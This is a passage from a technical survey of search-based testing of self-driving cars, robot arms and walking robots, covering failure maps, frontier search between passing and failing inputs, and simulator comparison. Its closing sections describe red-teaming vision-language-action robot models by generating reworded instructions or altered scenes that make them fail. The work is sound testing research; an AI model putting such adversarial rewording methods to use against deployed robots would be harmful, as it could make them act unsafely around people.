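| DeepJanus | 5.2 |

DeepHyperion also filled more cells with failures for every pair of descriptors. It averaged at least 10.5 such cells for each pair and reached 53.4 on the map of lateral position and steering variation, where DeepJanus averaged 5.1.

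The comparison doesn't show that DeepHyperion is better at finding failures in general, because DeepJanus has a different aim. A road on which the car fails badly is of little use to DeepJanus unless it is close to a road the car handles. DeepJanus's failures were also more varied relative to their number. Its 5.2 failures filled 5.1 cells, while DeepHyperion's 183 failures filled 53.4. This is partly because a few failures rarely land in the same cell of a large map. For the pair of descriptors with only 10.5 failing cells, DeepHyperion found at least 13 failures per cell, so it often rediscovered failures of the same kind.

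The experiment did not compare MAP-Elites with random road generation or with an ordinary optimiser that used only the failure score, so it is unclear how many of the failures were due to MAP-Elites and how many to a car that fails easily. An ordinary optimiser might also have found a more severe failure than any in the archive.

Another problem is that mean lateral position overlaps with the failure score. The score depends on the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, and mean lateral position is the average of that distance. In a lane four metres wide, a car that averages more than 2.0 metres from the centre must have left its lane at some point, whatever the road was like, so every filled cell in that range contains a failure. Below 2.0 metres, a high average still makes a failure more likely, so a search that spreads along this axis is also pushed towards failures.

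The results fit this explanation, since the three pairs with lateral position found the most failures. But the number of failures varied between runs, with standard deviations of 43 to 88, so the differences between pairs may be partly chance. The overlap also can't explain the gap to DeepJanus, because even the pairs without lateral position found about 27 times as many failures as DeepJanus. The overlap matters more for the variety of failures, because two failures in different cells may differ only in how long the car stayed near the edge of its lane, which is a difference in severity rather than kind.

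### Failure probability in each cell

An elite shows that a failure is possible in its cell, but not how often similar roads cause one. DeepHyperion also counts all the roads that landed in each cell during the search, including those it discarded. If the car failed on k of the n roads in a cell, the estimated failure probability for that cell is p = k/n.

This estimate is unreliable when n is small, since a cell with one road and one failure gets 100 per cent. The researchers therefore add a Wilson confidence interval, whose lower bound is

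lower bound = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

They mark a cell as a high-risk combination only if p is above 0.8 and the lower bound is above 0.65. They don't state the confidence level. At the usual 95 per cent, z is 1.96, and the rule gives these results:

| Failures in the cell | Estimate | Lower bound | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | no |
| 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.64 | no |
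| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | yes |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.68 | yes |

A cell with a 90% failure rate qualifies with twenty roads but not with ten. Even if every road causes a failure, a cell needs at least eight roads to qualify.

The interval assumes that the roads in a cell are independent, but in an evolutionary search they aren't. Suppose 30 per cent of roads with five turns and a sharp bend make the car fail. The search finds one of these failures and mutates the road slightly twenty times. The new roads stay in the same cell, and 18 of them cause a failure because they are nearly identical to the original. The rule now marks the cell as high-risk, with a lower bound of 70 per cent, when the true rate is 30. More of these mutations would narrow the interval without bringing the estimate closer to 30.

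A tester can correct this by generating new random roads for the suspicious cells and estimating the failure rate from those roads alone. This takes perhaps twenty runs per cell when the descriptors are turns and radius. It may take far more when they are steering variation or lateral position, because the tester can measure those only after the drive.

Zohdinasab and colleagues found clear high-risk regions on the maps that combined lateral position with steering variation or tightest radius, but none on the map of turns and radius. They suggest that behaviour may explain failures better than road shape does. For lateral position, overlap with the failure score explains the result at least as well, because cars that drive near the edge of the lane would be expected to leave it more often. The paper also defines lateral position as distance from the lane centre but then describes cars near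 the edge as having a lower value, so a developer should check the direction of this axis before relying on the map.

Turns and radius may leave out something important, such as whether the sharp bend comes immediately after another bend. If so, each cell would mix safe roads with dangerous ones, and no cell would reach 80 per cent. A map without high-risk cells therefore doesn't mean the failures are random.

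### Merging maps from two simulators

A cell full of failures can also result from a fault in the simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* ran its pedestrian tests in two commercial simulators, whose results differed on which scenarios violated the safety requirement. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, use such differences to filter failures. Their method, called digital siblings, combines two general-purpose simulators to predict what would happen in a digital twin, an accurate simulation of one particular vehicle. They assume the tester has no twin, since building one can take up to five years.

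The method has four steps:

1. Run DeepHyperion separately in each simulator, here BeamNG and Udacity, with number of turns and curvature as descriptors.
2. Drive every road from one simulator in the other as well, so that both have results for the same roads.
3. Calculate the failure probability of each cell in each simulator.
4. Multiply the two probabilities to get the merged map.

In one experiment, roads with three curves and a maximum curvature of 0.25 caused failures in the Udacity simulator but never in BeamNG, so their merged failure probability was zero. The car also passed all of these roads in the digital twin. Roads with one curve and a curvature of 0.23 always caused failures in both simulators and caused them half the time in the twin.

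Biagiola and colleagues tested three steering networks. They trained one version of each on the simulators' own images and another on images that a neural network had made to look realistic. The twin simulated a one-sixteenth-scale electric car. The table shows how well the failure probabilities in the cells correlated with those in the twin.

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
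| Dave-2, simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2, realistic | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, realistic | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, realistic | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The merged map had the highest correlation in four of six cases, although two of those leads were 0.01 or less. Its correlation averaged 0.55, compared with 0.54 for BeamNG alone and 0.47 for Udacity alone. Merging therefore mainly protects a tester from choosing the worse simulator, which the tester can't identify beforehand without a digital twin. This protection isn't certain, because in the last row the merged map did worse than either simulator alone. Merging also requires driving every road twice.

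Multiplying the probabilities suits a team that can run only a few tests on a real vehicle and wants to avoid false alarms. It is less suitable for finding varied failures, because if only one simulator reproduces a real weakness, the merged map gives it a probability of zero and that kind of failure is lost. The product also isn't a realistic failure rate, since it is 25 per cent when both simulators give a probability of 50 per cent. A tester who wants to keep unusual failures can store both probabilities and look more closely at cells where the two differ.

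*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), which describes roads by the angle and length of their segments, continues this work with several simulators. Other recent work moves from empty roads to traffic with several self-driving cars. EVITA, the tool in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), sets the timing of traffic lights and configures the cars on a given map. It uses NSGA-II to maximise the number and variety of interactions between the cars while using as few cars as possible. As in AmbieGen, variety is a score to trade off against others, so EVITA doesn't reserve a place for each kind of interaction as a grid would. Interactions aren't necessarily failures, and a busy junction where every car yields correctly could score well. But using fewer cars should help with debugging, because a developer who finds a crash has fewer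 vehicles to rule out as its cause.

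## Map the frontier between passing and failing

In the nine-cell example, the car passes on road B, whose tightest bend has a radius of 45 metres, and leaves its lane on road D, a mutation of B with a 27-metre bend. It starts to fail somewhere between those two radii. MAP-Elites moves further from that point instead of searching for it, because it replaces D with road E, a worse failure on a 22-metre bend. A developer who sees only E learns that the car fails on very tight bends, but not whether it can manage a 35-metre bend.

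*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) searches for this border directly. It defines the frontier as a set of pairs of similar inputs, where the system passes on one input and fails on the other. Riccio and Tonella's tool, DeepJanus, collects such pairs. They also expect failures next to a pass to be more realistic, because a search for failures alone can drift towards test roads that no one would build. However, these failures are often less severe, since a self-driving car that has only just begun to fail will often be barely outside its lane.

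### How DeepJanus searches in pairs

To create a pair, DeepJanus takes an input that the system handles correctly, copies it twice and mutates one copy. Later mutations also change one member at a time, by moving a control point of the digit or road. NSGA-II then selects pairs by two objectives. For a pair with members m₁ and m₂, the first objective, which the search maximises, is

f₁ = (distance to the nearest pair in the archive) − k × dist(m₁, m₂)

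It rewards pairs that differ from those already found and whose members resemble each other. The other objective, which the search minimises, uses the safety margins described earlier, positive for a pass and negative for a failure:

f₂ = margin(m₁) × margin(m₂) if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

| Margins | Product | f₂ | Position of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | both pass |
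| 0.4 and −0.1 | −0.04 | −1 | on the frontier |
| −0.1 and −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | both fail |

Two severe failures, with margins of −1 and −2, would score 2, far worse than any pair in the table. The objective therefore steers the search back toward the frontier when both members fail severely. Every pair on the frontier scores −1 on f₂, so the search ranks those pairs by f₁ alone.

The constant k was 0.1 for digits and only 0.01 for roads. A pair of roads that is 51 units from the archive, with members 60 units apart, therefore scores 50.4. This is higher than the 49.9 for a pair that is 50 units from the archive, with members only 10 units apart. For roads, then, f₁ does little to keep the two members alike, and their similarity depends mostly on the archive.

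DeepJanus only lets pairs on the frontier enter its archive. If a new pair is further than a threshold from its nearest neighbour in the archive, the archive keeps both. Otherwise it keeps the pair whose members are closer together. The archive is unstructured, like the one in novelty search, except that it chooses between similar solutions by how precisely they locate the frontier. A higher threshold gives a shorter and coarser list of pairs. DeepJanus sets no upper limit on the distance within a pair, so a pair with very different members can enter the archive if it is far from every other pair.

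The search can still settle on one stretch of the frontier. To prevent this, DeepJanus regularly replaces a few of the worst pairs (at most 10 of 100 for digits and 2 of 12 for roads) with new ones made from starting inputs that haven't yet led to a pair in the archive. Riccio and Tonella don't report how much this repopulation contributes. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), a version of that paper's search with a similar step covered more clusters of failures on all five systems tested. The largest gain was from 75 to 86 per cent.

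### Good and poor versions of the same system

If the frontier is a useful measure, it should differ between a good system and a poor one. Riccio and Tonella trained two versions of a digit classifier, with test accuracies of 99.1 and 84.3 per cent. They also trained two versions of a lane-keeping car, one on 30 varied roads and the other on a single wavy road. They checked how many failing inputs on each frontier lay inside the validity domain.

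Each digit image went to one human rater and counted as valid if the rater named the digit the search had started from. The standard for roads was an American highway guideline, which recommends a minimum bend radius of 47 feet (14.3 metres) at 15 miles per hour, the speed of the car in the tests.

They also measured the frontier radius, the average distance of the frontier inputs from a simple reference input, which was a digit in a computer font or a straight road. The inner radius uses the passing member of each pair, and the outer radius uses the failing one.

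| System | Failing inputs inside the validity domain | Inner radius | Outer radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, well trained | 69 of 90 (77%) | 10.58 | 10.60 |
| Digits, poorly trained | 82 of 90 (91%) | 10.28 | 10.33 |
| Car, well trained | 1 of 142 (1%) | 55.97 | 57.24 |
| Car, poorly trained | 56 of 229 (24%) | 52.85 | 55.57 |

For both systems, the share of valid inputs differed between the good and poor versions in the expected direction. Raters were also less sure about the good classifier's valid images, averaging 0.46 for confidence on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the poor one. Still, people could read more than three quarters of the images that a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy got wrong.

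The car's result depends heavily on the 47-foot limit. The single valid road exceeded it by less than half a foot, and the other 141 had an average radius of about 37 feet. With a limit of 37 feet, roughly half of them would have counted as valid. A bend with a 37-foot radius breaks the guideline, but at 15 miles per hour it requires only about 0.4 g of sideways acceleration, which tyres on dry asphalt can normally provide. A failure next to a pass also isn't necessarily realistic, since the good car could drive many roads that the guideline rules out.

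The radius is a weaker measure. The poor classifier makes about 17 times as many errors on the test set as the good one, yet its outer radius is only 2.5 per cent smaller. Riccio and Tonella describe the radius as significantly larger for the better system, but the p-value for the car's outer radius is 0.093, above their threshold of 0.05. Human raters separated the versions more clearly. When two of them compared one input from each frontier and agreed on which was easier, they chose the poor version's input in 77 of 81 cases for digits and 79 of 88 for roads.

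The difference in radius may be small partly because the reference is a digit in a computer font. Ordinary handwriting is already far from that reference, so much of the radius probably comes from the handwriting and not from the mutations. The radius is also an average, so it hides the failures closest to the reference, which matter most. If 99 failures lie at distance 60 and one at distance 5, the radius is 59.45, although the agent fails on an input close to the simplest possible one. The tester should therefore report the smallest distance as well.

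The radius also depends on the search. DLFuzz, the tool that adds faint noise to pixels, gave the good classifier a radius of only 9.89. Riccio and Tonella take this as a sign that DeepJanus explores the frontier more thoroughly. But if a better search gives a larger radius, testers can compare two agents by radius only if they use the same tool, settings and budget for both.

### When a frontier outside the domain means a pass

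Riccio and Tonella propose a simple quality check, which a system passes if its frontier lies outside the validity domain. Passing the check means that the agent passes on every valid input, provided that it passes on at least one and that small changes can lead from any valid input to any other without leaving the domain. If the agent also failed on a valid input, a tester could move from the pass to the failure in small steps, and somewhere on the way a pass would sit next to a failure. That pair would be part of the frontier, and it would lie inside the domain.

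This requires the domain to be one connected region. If snow is a setting that is either on or off, no series of small changes leads from a clear road to a snowy one. A car that passes on every clear road and fails on every snowy one has no frontier in either region, so the check would pass the car. The tester needs at least one passing input in each separate part of the domain. DeepJanus started only from passing inputs on clear days.

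The argument also holds only if the search is complete. A pocket of failures inside the domain has its own frontier, but the search must reach the pocket or its edge to find it. A search that uses only one kind of mutation can miss a lot. For example, one that only bends strokes would never produce the noisy but readable digits from DLFuzz. The archive threshold also leaves smaller gaps because it drops pairs that resemble others.

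Finally, the tester must know where the domain ends, and the frontier is often close to that edge. *Finding a boundary between valid and invalid regions of the input space* (2018) points out that inputs near the edge may be valid in the specification but invalid in the finished program. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) proposes searching for boundaries even when the specification is incomplete or missing. In that case, the pairs found can help people decide what the agent should handle, but they can't show that it has passed.

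### Starting the car in a difficult position

The frontier can also separate states within a single drive. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, leave the track unchanged and vary the car's starting position, direction and speed. In one of their pairs of starting states, only the speed differs. The car stays on the road when it starts at about 24 kilometres per hour and leaves it when it starts at about 27.

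Their tool, GenBo, starts with a pair of similar states from which the car recovers. It then creates up to three successively harder versions of the pair by moving the car away from the lane centre, turning it or speeding it up. Using binary search, GenBo tests the hardest version and, if the car fails from both states, tries one in the middle. Unlike DeepJanus, GenBo limits how much the two states in a pair can differ. The limits are 0.4 metres, 3 kilometres per hour and 7.2 degrees.

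A tester could also use binary search on a MAP-Elites archive to find where a known kind of failure begins. Five drives on roads between road B and road D would narrow the 18-metre gap in radius to about 0.6 metres, provided the car fails on every bend tighter than the critical one.

Biagiola and Tonella compared GenBo with an ordinary optimiser that always kept the pair on which the car strayed furthest from the lane centre. GenBo found an average of 6.1 frontier pairs per run, while the optimiser found 1.8. An optimiser that selects for severity is likely to overshoot the frontier, so this result shows how much worse it is at locating the frontier but not how severe its failures were.

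The test used four versions of a Dave-2 steering network, saved at successive stages of training, and an autopilot that knows the whole track. To compare these drivers, Biagiola and Tonella also started each one from the states in the others' pairs and counted how often it recovered. Their radius measures how far the failing states are from a stationary car in the middle of the lane, on a scale from 0 to 1.

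| Driver | Frontier pairs per run | Radius | Recovery from other drivers' states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, earliest version | 10.7 | 0.63 | 16% |
| Network, second version | 7.8 | 0.72 | 55% |
| Network, third version | 4.8 | 0.75 | 72% |
| Network, final version | 5.9 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Autopilot | 1.3 | 0.75 | 99% |

The radius hardly changes after the second version and can't distinguish the third network from the autopilot. It measures how far out the failures lie, not how many there are. The recovery rate does distinguish the autopilot from the networks, but it requires several drivers. A tester with one agent and a trusted reference driver can still use part of the method. For example, the autopilot recovered from 89 per cent of the states where the final network had failed, so most of those failures were avoidable.

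Failures near the frontier are especially likely to be flaky, because a small disturbance can change the result. GenBo re-runs each pair three times and keeps it if one state passes and the other fails at least twice. This filter is weak because a pair has an even chance of being kept even if the car fails half the time from both states. After the search, Biagiola and Tonella repeated each pair ten more times but kept it if the results differed even once. For a noisy agent, it makes more sense to estimate the failure rate on both sides of the frontier and look for where it rises.

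### Boundaries that belong to the game

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) find test states without running the agent. Their program plays Super Mario Bros. by trying actions and backing up whenever Mario dies, until it completes the level. They record a boundary state wherever the successful path passes a branch from which the program had to back up. Mario can still survive from there, but a wrong move leads to certain death. To test an agent, they replay the path up to a boundary state and let the agent play the next 40 steps.

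An agent with many available moves died in about 38 per cent of these tests, and one that could only run and jump to the right died in about 10 per cent. Tests a few steps before or after the boundary states exposed further failures. This method avoids impossible scenarios, because the program got through from every boundary state. The same tests also work for any agent, but they show where the game becomes dangerous, not where a particular agent starts to fail. They all lie along one path through the level, so they offer less variety than an archive could.

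*Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) maps a frontier for agents that keep learning after release. Its heatmap shows how much the environment can change before the agent can no longer adapt or loses its earlier abilities. This test differs from the others because the agent changes during it.

### One border or several

A long list of frontier pairs may describe only one border. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) gives the example of a program that checks dates. The program accepts 28 February but rejects 29 February in both 2021 and 2022, which gives two different pairs that show the same rule. The 229 failing roads on the poor car's frontier could likewise come from a few weaknesses.

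*SETBVE* (2026) addresses this by storing pairs in a MAP-Elites grid. The score measures how sharply the output changes for a small change in the input. The descriptors include input length, how many of the two inputs cause an error and, for programs that classify inputs, which two categories the inputs fall into. In a program that classifies body mass index, pairs on the border between "normal" and "overweight" therefore go in different cells from pairs on the border between "overweight" and "obese". The two February pairs would share a cell.

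Since a cell holds only one pair, the search then returns to the input space around 100 of the strongest pairs and looks for 30 more near each, spread along the border. The tester first learns which borders exist, then what shape they have. This method suits ordinary software functions, which run almost instantly. With a driving simulator, running 3,000 pairs once would take about four days at a minute per drive, so a tester would have to trace far fewer borders. The tester could also choose descriptors that suit a car, such as whether it leaves the lane on the left or right, and before or after the bend.

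SETBVE's score doesn't use an oracle, so a high-scoring pair may show a correct change, such as the one from "normal" to "overweight". Someone still has to judge whether the border is in the right place. *Understanding on the Edge LLM generated Boundary Test Explanations* (2026) notes that testers often struggle to explain why a pair marks a meaningful border. In the study, 27 software professionals rated explanations written by a language model.

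## Test robots that work with people or follow instructions

People react to the robots they work with, and some failures need both an awkward environment and awkward human behaviour. Nikolaidis gives the example of a robot arm that puts a pot back on the stove after the user has poured out the boiling water. The arm does well in a user study, but is then used in a home where the stove is far from the sink. One day the user forgets to empty the pot. The arm reaches its torque limit as it stretches towards the stove and drops the full pot, which it wouldn't have done if the pot had been empty or the stove had been closer.

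A tester therefore has to put a simulated person in each scenario and let the search vary that person's behaviour along with the scene. An ordinary optimiser tends to find absurd behaviour, such as a user always pushing the joystick away from the object he wants. The robot fails, but a developer learns little because nobody behaves that way.

### Guessing which bottle the user wants

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) tests shared autonomy with a robot arm that a user steers with a joystick towards one of several bottles on a table. The arm isn't given the user's choice of bottle, so it infers the goal from the joystick input and helps by moving towards it.

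The system under test is a published method called hindsight optimization, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose because it had worked robustly in many settings. It gives each bottle a probability of being the goal. Since it assumes that users take roughly the shortest route, a push towards a bottle raises that bottle's probability. In the implementation they tested, the arm's velocity is

u = u_robot + u_user

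where u_user is the velocity the joystick asks for and u_robot is the velocity the arm adds towards the likely goals.

A scenario with two bottles has nine parameters. Four are the bottles' coordinates, within an area of 25 by 20 centimetres. The other five describe the simulated user's path by shifting five waypoints sideways, each by up to 5 centimetres, from a straight line between the gripper and the user's bottle. The user steers towards the next waypoint and pushes more gently as the arm gets closer to it. The failure score is the time the arm takes to reach the user's bottle, and a run fails if that time reaches the 10-second limit.

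One descriptor is the distance between the user's bottle and the nearest other bottle. The other measures how erratic the person is, in one of two ways. Variation is the square root of the summed squares of the five shifts, so it is zero for a straight line. Rationality is the number β in a model of how people choose a movement u:

P(u) ∝ exp(−β × C(u))

where C(u) is the length of the movement plus the distance still left to the bottle afterwards. If β is 0, the person moves at random, and if it is very large, the person heads straight for the bottle. The program looks for the β between 0 and 1,000 that best explains what the simulated user did.

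These descriptors keep scenarios with absurd users from filling the whole archive. A scenario with a wildly erratic user can fill only the cells for erratic users, so it can't displace one in which the arm fails a careful user. The tester can then look up how much noise the arm tolerates at each distance between bottles.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random search and with CMA-ES, which only maximized completion time. They ran each method five times, with 10,000 simulated scenarios per run. The table shows coverage and, in brackets, the average completion time per filled cell, calculated from their QD-scores.

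| Descriptors | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22% (6.2 s) | 25% (7.3 s) | 63% (6.4 s) |
| Distance and variation, two bottles | 48% (6.4 s) | 39% (7.6 s) | 63% (7.1 s) |
| Distance and variation, three bottles | 42% (7.2 s) | 35% (8.4 s) | 57% (7.8 s) |

MAP-Elites covered the most cells on every grid, although the coverage figures include cells without a failure. CMA-ES had the longest average time, but MAP-Elites also filled many cells where the arm does well, which lowers its average. No run can score more than 10 seconds, so the study can't show whether CMA-ES found worse failures or how much severity a broad search gives up.

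Random search did especially badly on the grid that included rationality. A single waypoint off the straight line makes a low β more likely, so random sampling almost never produces careful users, for whom a failure matters most.

### Why the arm stopped at the wrong bottle

Some failures were predictable. When the bottles stood close together and the user's input was noisy, the system assigned high confidence to the wrong bottle and moved the arm to it. But the archive also had failures in cells where the user steered almost perfectly. In these, one bottle stood directly behind the other, and the arm stopped at the front one on its way to the back one.

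Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed the scenarios and inspected the code to find out why. The method assigns a constant cost to each step when the arm is far from a bottle, but when the arm is close, the cost falls with the remaining distance. The nearest bottle therefore has a much lower cost than the others, and the method infers with near certainty that it is the goal. Removing the falling part of the cost fixed both the noisy example and the one with the bottles in line. They suggest making the distance at which the cost starts to fall depend on how far apart the bottles are.

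The simulated user also contributed to the timeouts by pushing gently near a waypoint, which made u_user small enough for u_robot to cancel. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis made the user push as hard as possible, the arm came free. They conclude that a real user would always reach the bottle eventually, but would have to push against the robot. The cost function is still faulty, but the consequences are less serious than the timeouts suggest.

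Neither descriptor records whether the bottles are aligned. The search found this failure because it kept a slow scenario for careful users, and people discovered the cause by watching that scenario. Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose adding alignment as a descriptor in the next search.

They also used MAP-Elites on an alternative method, linear policy blending, which takes a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's. The table held one bottle and one obstacle, and the weights were 0.4 for the user and 0.6 for the robot. The search found collisions even with a nearly perfect user. If the user steers left around the obstacle and the robot steers right at the same speed, the arm moves sideways at only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of that speed and continues almost straight into the obstacle. Earlier theoretical work had predicted such collisions, and hindsight optimization avoided them.

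### Predicting slow interactions

Many jobs that people share with robots take minutes, rather than the seconds needed to steer an arm to a bottle. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) tested an arm that stamps packages while a person labels them. The arm should work out which of three packages the person is reaching for and go to another. A simulated run takes a couple of minutes, so 10,000 runs would take about two weeks on one machine.

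They therefore trained a neural network to predict the outcome. The network first uses the positions of the packages and the settings of the simulated person to predict two maps of the workspace, one of where the person will spend time and one of where the robot will. It then uses these maps to predict the descriptors and the failure score, which here is the time to finish the task. Nikolaidis and his collaborators had found in earlier work on games that predicting such a map was essential for good performance.

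As in the surrogate-model search described earlier, the program alternates between filling a temporary archive from predictions and simulating a selection of its scenarios. It empties the temporary archive after each round because the retrained network leads the search to different cells. Before each simulation, a repair program makes the packages' positions valid. It moves any package placed outside the workspace to the nearest edge, so initially nothing in the score steered the search toward the interior, and the search could drift further and further out. Bhatt and colleagues stopped this by subtracting a penalty for the repair from the score.

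Bhatt and colleagues compared two versions of this method with random search, MAP-Elites and CMA-MAE, again after 10,000 simulated runs. On the bottle task, both versions had a higher QD-score than all three. The same was true on the package task when the descriptors were the distance between packages and the robot's highest confidence in a wrong goal. When the descriptors were the robot's path length and the waiting time, neither version significantly beat MAP-Elites. They explain that small random shifts of the packages easily change the path length, so prediction adds little.

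The network's main benefit was a high QD-score early in the search. On the package task it also saved computing time, because training a network takes little time compared with minutes of simulation. The advantage is smaller where a run lasts only seconds. One version used the network's gradients, which improved results on the bottle task but worsened them on one of the two package grids.

In the bottle task, the 2020 archive showed the arm doing well when the bottles were far apart and the user was careful. In 2023, MAP-Elites again found no failures in that region, but the search with the network did. A tester who had relied on the earlier archive would have thought the region safe. According to Nikolaidis, timeouts disappear only when the bottles are more than a certain distance apart.

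The robot's confidence in a wrong goal is a useful descriptor because it separates failures by their cause. In one failure, the person moved too fast for the robot to infer the goal, and both went for the same package. In another, the robot inferred the goal correctly, but the packages were placed so that it reached its joint limits and had to replan. In a third, the person and the robot worked on different packages until both needed the last one, and one of them had to wait.

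### Would a real person do that?

All the failures so far were found in simulation, though some also occurred on hardware. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced several on a real arm with real joystick input. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios, with a person copying the simulated person's movements in front of a real arm. This rules out the simulator as the sole cause, but because the person followed a script, it doesn't show that people would move that way on their own. Bhatt and colleagues argue that finding such rare failures with people acting freely would take very many participants, and that the robot's unexpected behaviour might endanger them.

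The simulated people are also simple. In 2020, the person was a fixed path with five sideways shifts. The main package experiments varied only the packages' positions, and an additional experiment varied the person's speed and rationality. None of these simulated people could forget to empty a pot. A measure of noise is also an imperfect measure of realism, because forgetting a pot is ordinary even though it departs far from ideal behaviour, while a particular pattern of five tiny shifts may never occur in a real person's hand movements.

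Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest placing objects as in the failure scenarios and watching whether participants do what the simulated user did. This would need far fewer people than waiting for the failure to occur by chance, because the objects are already arranged in a way that led to failure in simulation. Nikolaidis would also like to learn a compact model of human behaviour from data and search within it, as testers do with generated scenes. Such a model would probably exclude a lot of unrealistic behaviour, but it would also miss behaviour that is absent from its data.

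### Difficult ground

Walking robots can be tested without a simulated person. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) searched in simulation for terrains that challenge the controllers of a two-legged and a four-legged robot. Varied terrains don't guarantee varied failures. On the Bipedal Walker task described earlier, quality-diversity search found more faults than random testing but not noticeably more failing cells. However, Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues report different failure modes in their archive, including some they hadn't necessarily expected.

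### Rewording an instruction

Newer robots take instructions in words. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. In an example from *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a robot obeys "push coke can" but misses the can when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

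Their method, Q-DIG, searches for such wordings without changing the task. Its archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as slang, rare vocabulary, unnecessary adverbs or a needless breakdown into steps. Five styles come from earlier work, and the researchers added the other three after looking at instructions that had caused failures.

In each round, the program takes an instruction from the archive and gives it to GPT-4o, together with a picture of the scene and a target style. GPT-4o writes five sets of ten new instructions, and the program keeps the set whose instructions differ most from one another. The robot then attempts the task several times with each instruction. GPT-4o also classifies each instruction's actual style, and the program uses the usual MAP-Elites rule to determine whether to add the instruction to the archive.

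The failure score is unusual. If p is the share of runs in which the robot succeeds, the score is p × (1 − p):

| Success rate | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 |

The score peaks where the robot fails half the time, so Q-DIG searches near the boundary between passing and failing. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score to avoid instructions so strange that they no longer describe the task. An occasional success suggests that the robot can still carry out the request. But a natural instruction that the robot always fails also scores zero, and any instruction in the same style that it fails only some of the time will replace it. A tester should keep a separate list of the instructions that always fail and have a person read them.

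Q-DIG was compared with two other generators, Rephrase, which asks a language model for paraphrases, and Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), which feeds the instructions with the highest failure rates back to the model as examples. In simulation, Q-DIG filled 97 per cent of the style cells on one set of tasks and 91 per cent on another, while the others filled between 33 and 39 per cent. This is a weak test of variety, because only Q-DIG aimed at these eight styles, and the same judge sorted the instructions during the search and afterwards. The three methods' instructions were about equally varied by a measure of shared words and phrases, but Q-DIG's were more varied by a measure of meaning, significantly so on one set of tasks.

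The styles also describe only the wording. If slang and rare vocabulary make the gripper miss the can in the same way, the archive has two entries for one failure.

Srikanth and colleagues tested how damaging the instructions were by trying some of them on three models in simulation, 50 times each. The table gives success rates before any further training on the new wordings.

| Instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
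|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| Rephrase | 90.3% | 90.7% | 28.2% |
| ERT | 66.2% | 62.3% | 18.1% |
| Q-DIG | 63.9% | 67.5% | 33.7% |

ERT found harder instructions for two of the three models, as expected of a method that selects for failure. The gap was about 5 percentage points on π0.5 and 16 on GR00T N1.6. GR00T N1.6 did so badly on plain paraphrases that a tester would hardly need a search to show its weakness. Other simulated tasks were useless for this test because the models had learned to recognise the task from the picture alone, so changing the wording would not make them fail.

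Forty people compared the instructions for five tasks and ranked Q-DIG's as the most human-like, with an average rank of 1.67 against 2.10 for Rephrase and 2.24 for ERT. On a seven-point scale, Q-DIG scored about a point higher than ERT but did not differ significantly from Rephrase. This is better evidence of realism than there was for the simulated joystick users, but an instruction can sound human without being something people would say to a robot. The participants also wrote their own instructions, and running the robot on those would test realism more directly.

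Srikanth and colleagues then tried four of the instructions on a real arm, ten times each, with pushing a Coke can as the task.

| Instruction | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Wording 1 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wording 2 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wording 3 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Wording 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The simulation put the wordings in roughly the right order. The largest difference between the simulation and the real arm, on wording 1, could be chance, since two sets of ten runs with the same true success rate would differ this much about 9 per cent of the time. If the difference is real, it illustrates the problem with the score, because a search run on the real arm would have given wording 1 zero even though it did the most harm there.

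### Rearranging the scene

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, keep the instruction fixed and vary the scene. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 parameters, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the light. If the instruction mentions a bowl next to a plate and the search moves the two apart, a repair program moves them back together. The descriptors are the model's activations just before it outputs the robot's first movement, compressed to two numbers, so two scenes count as different if the model processes them differently.

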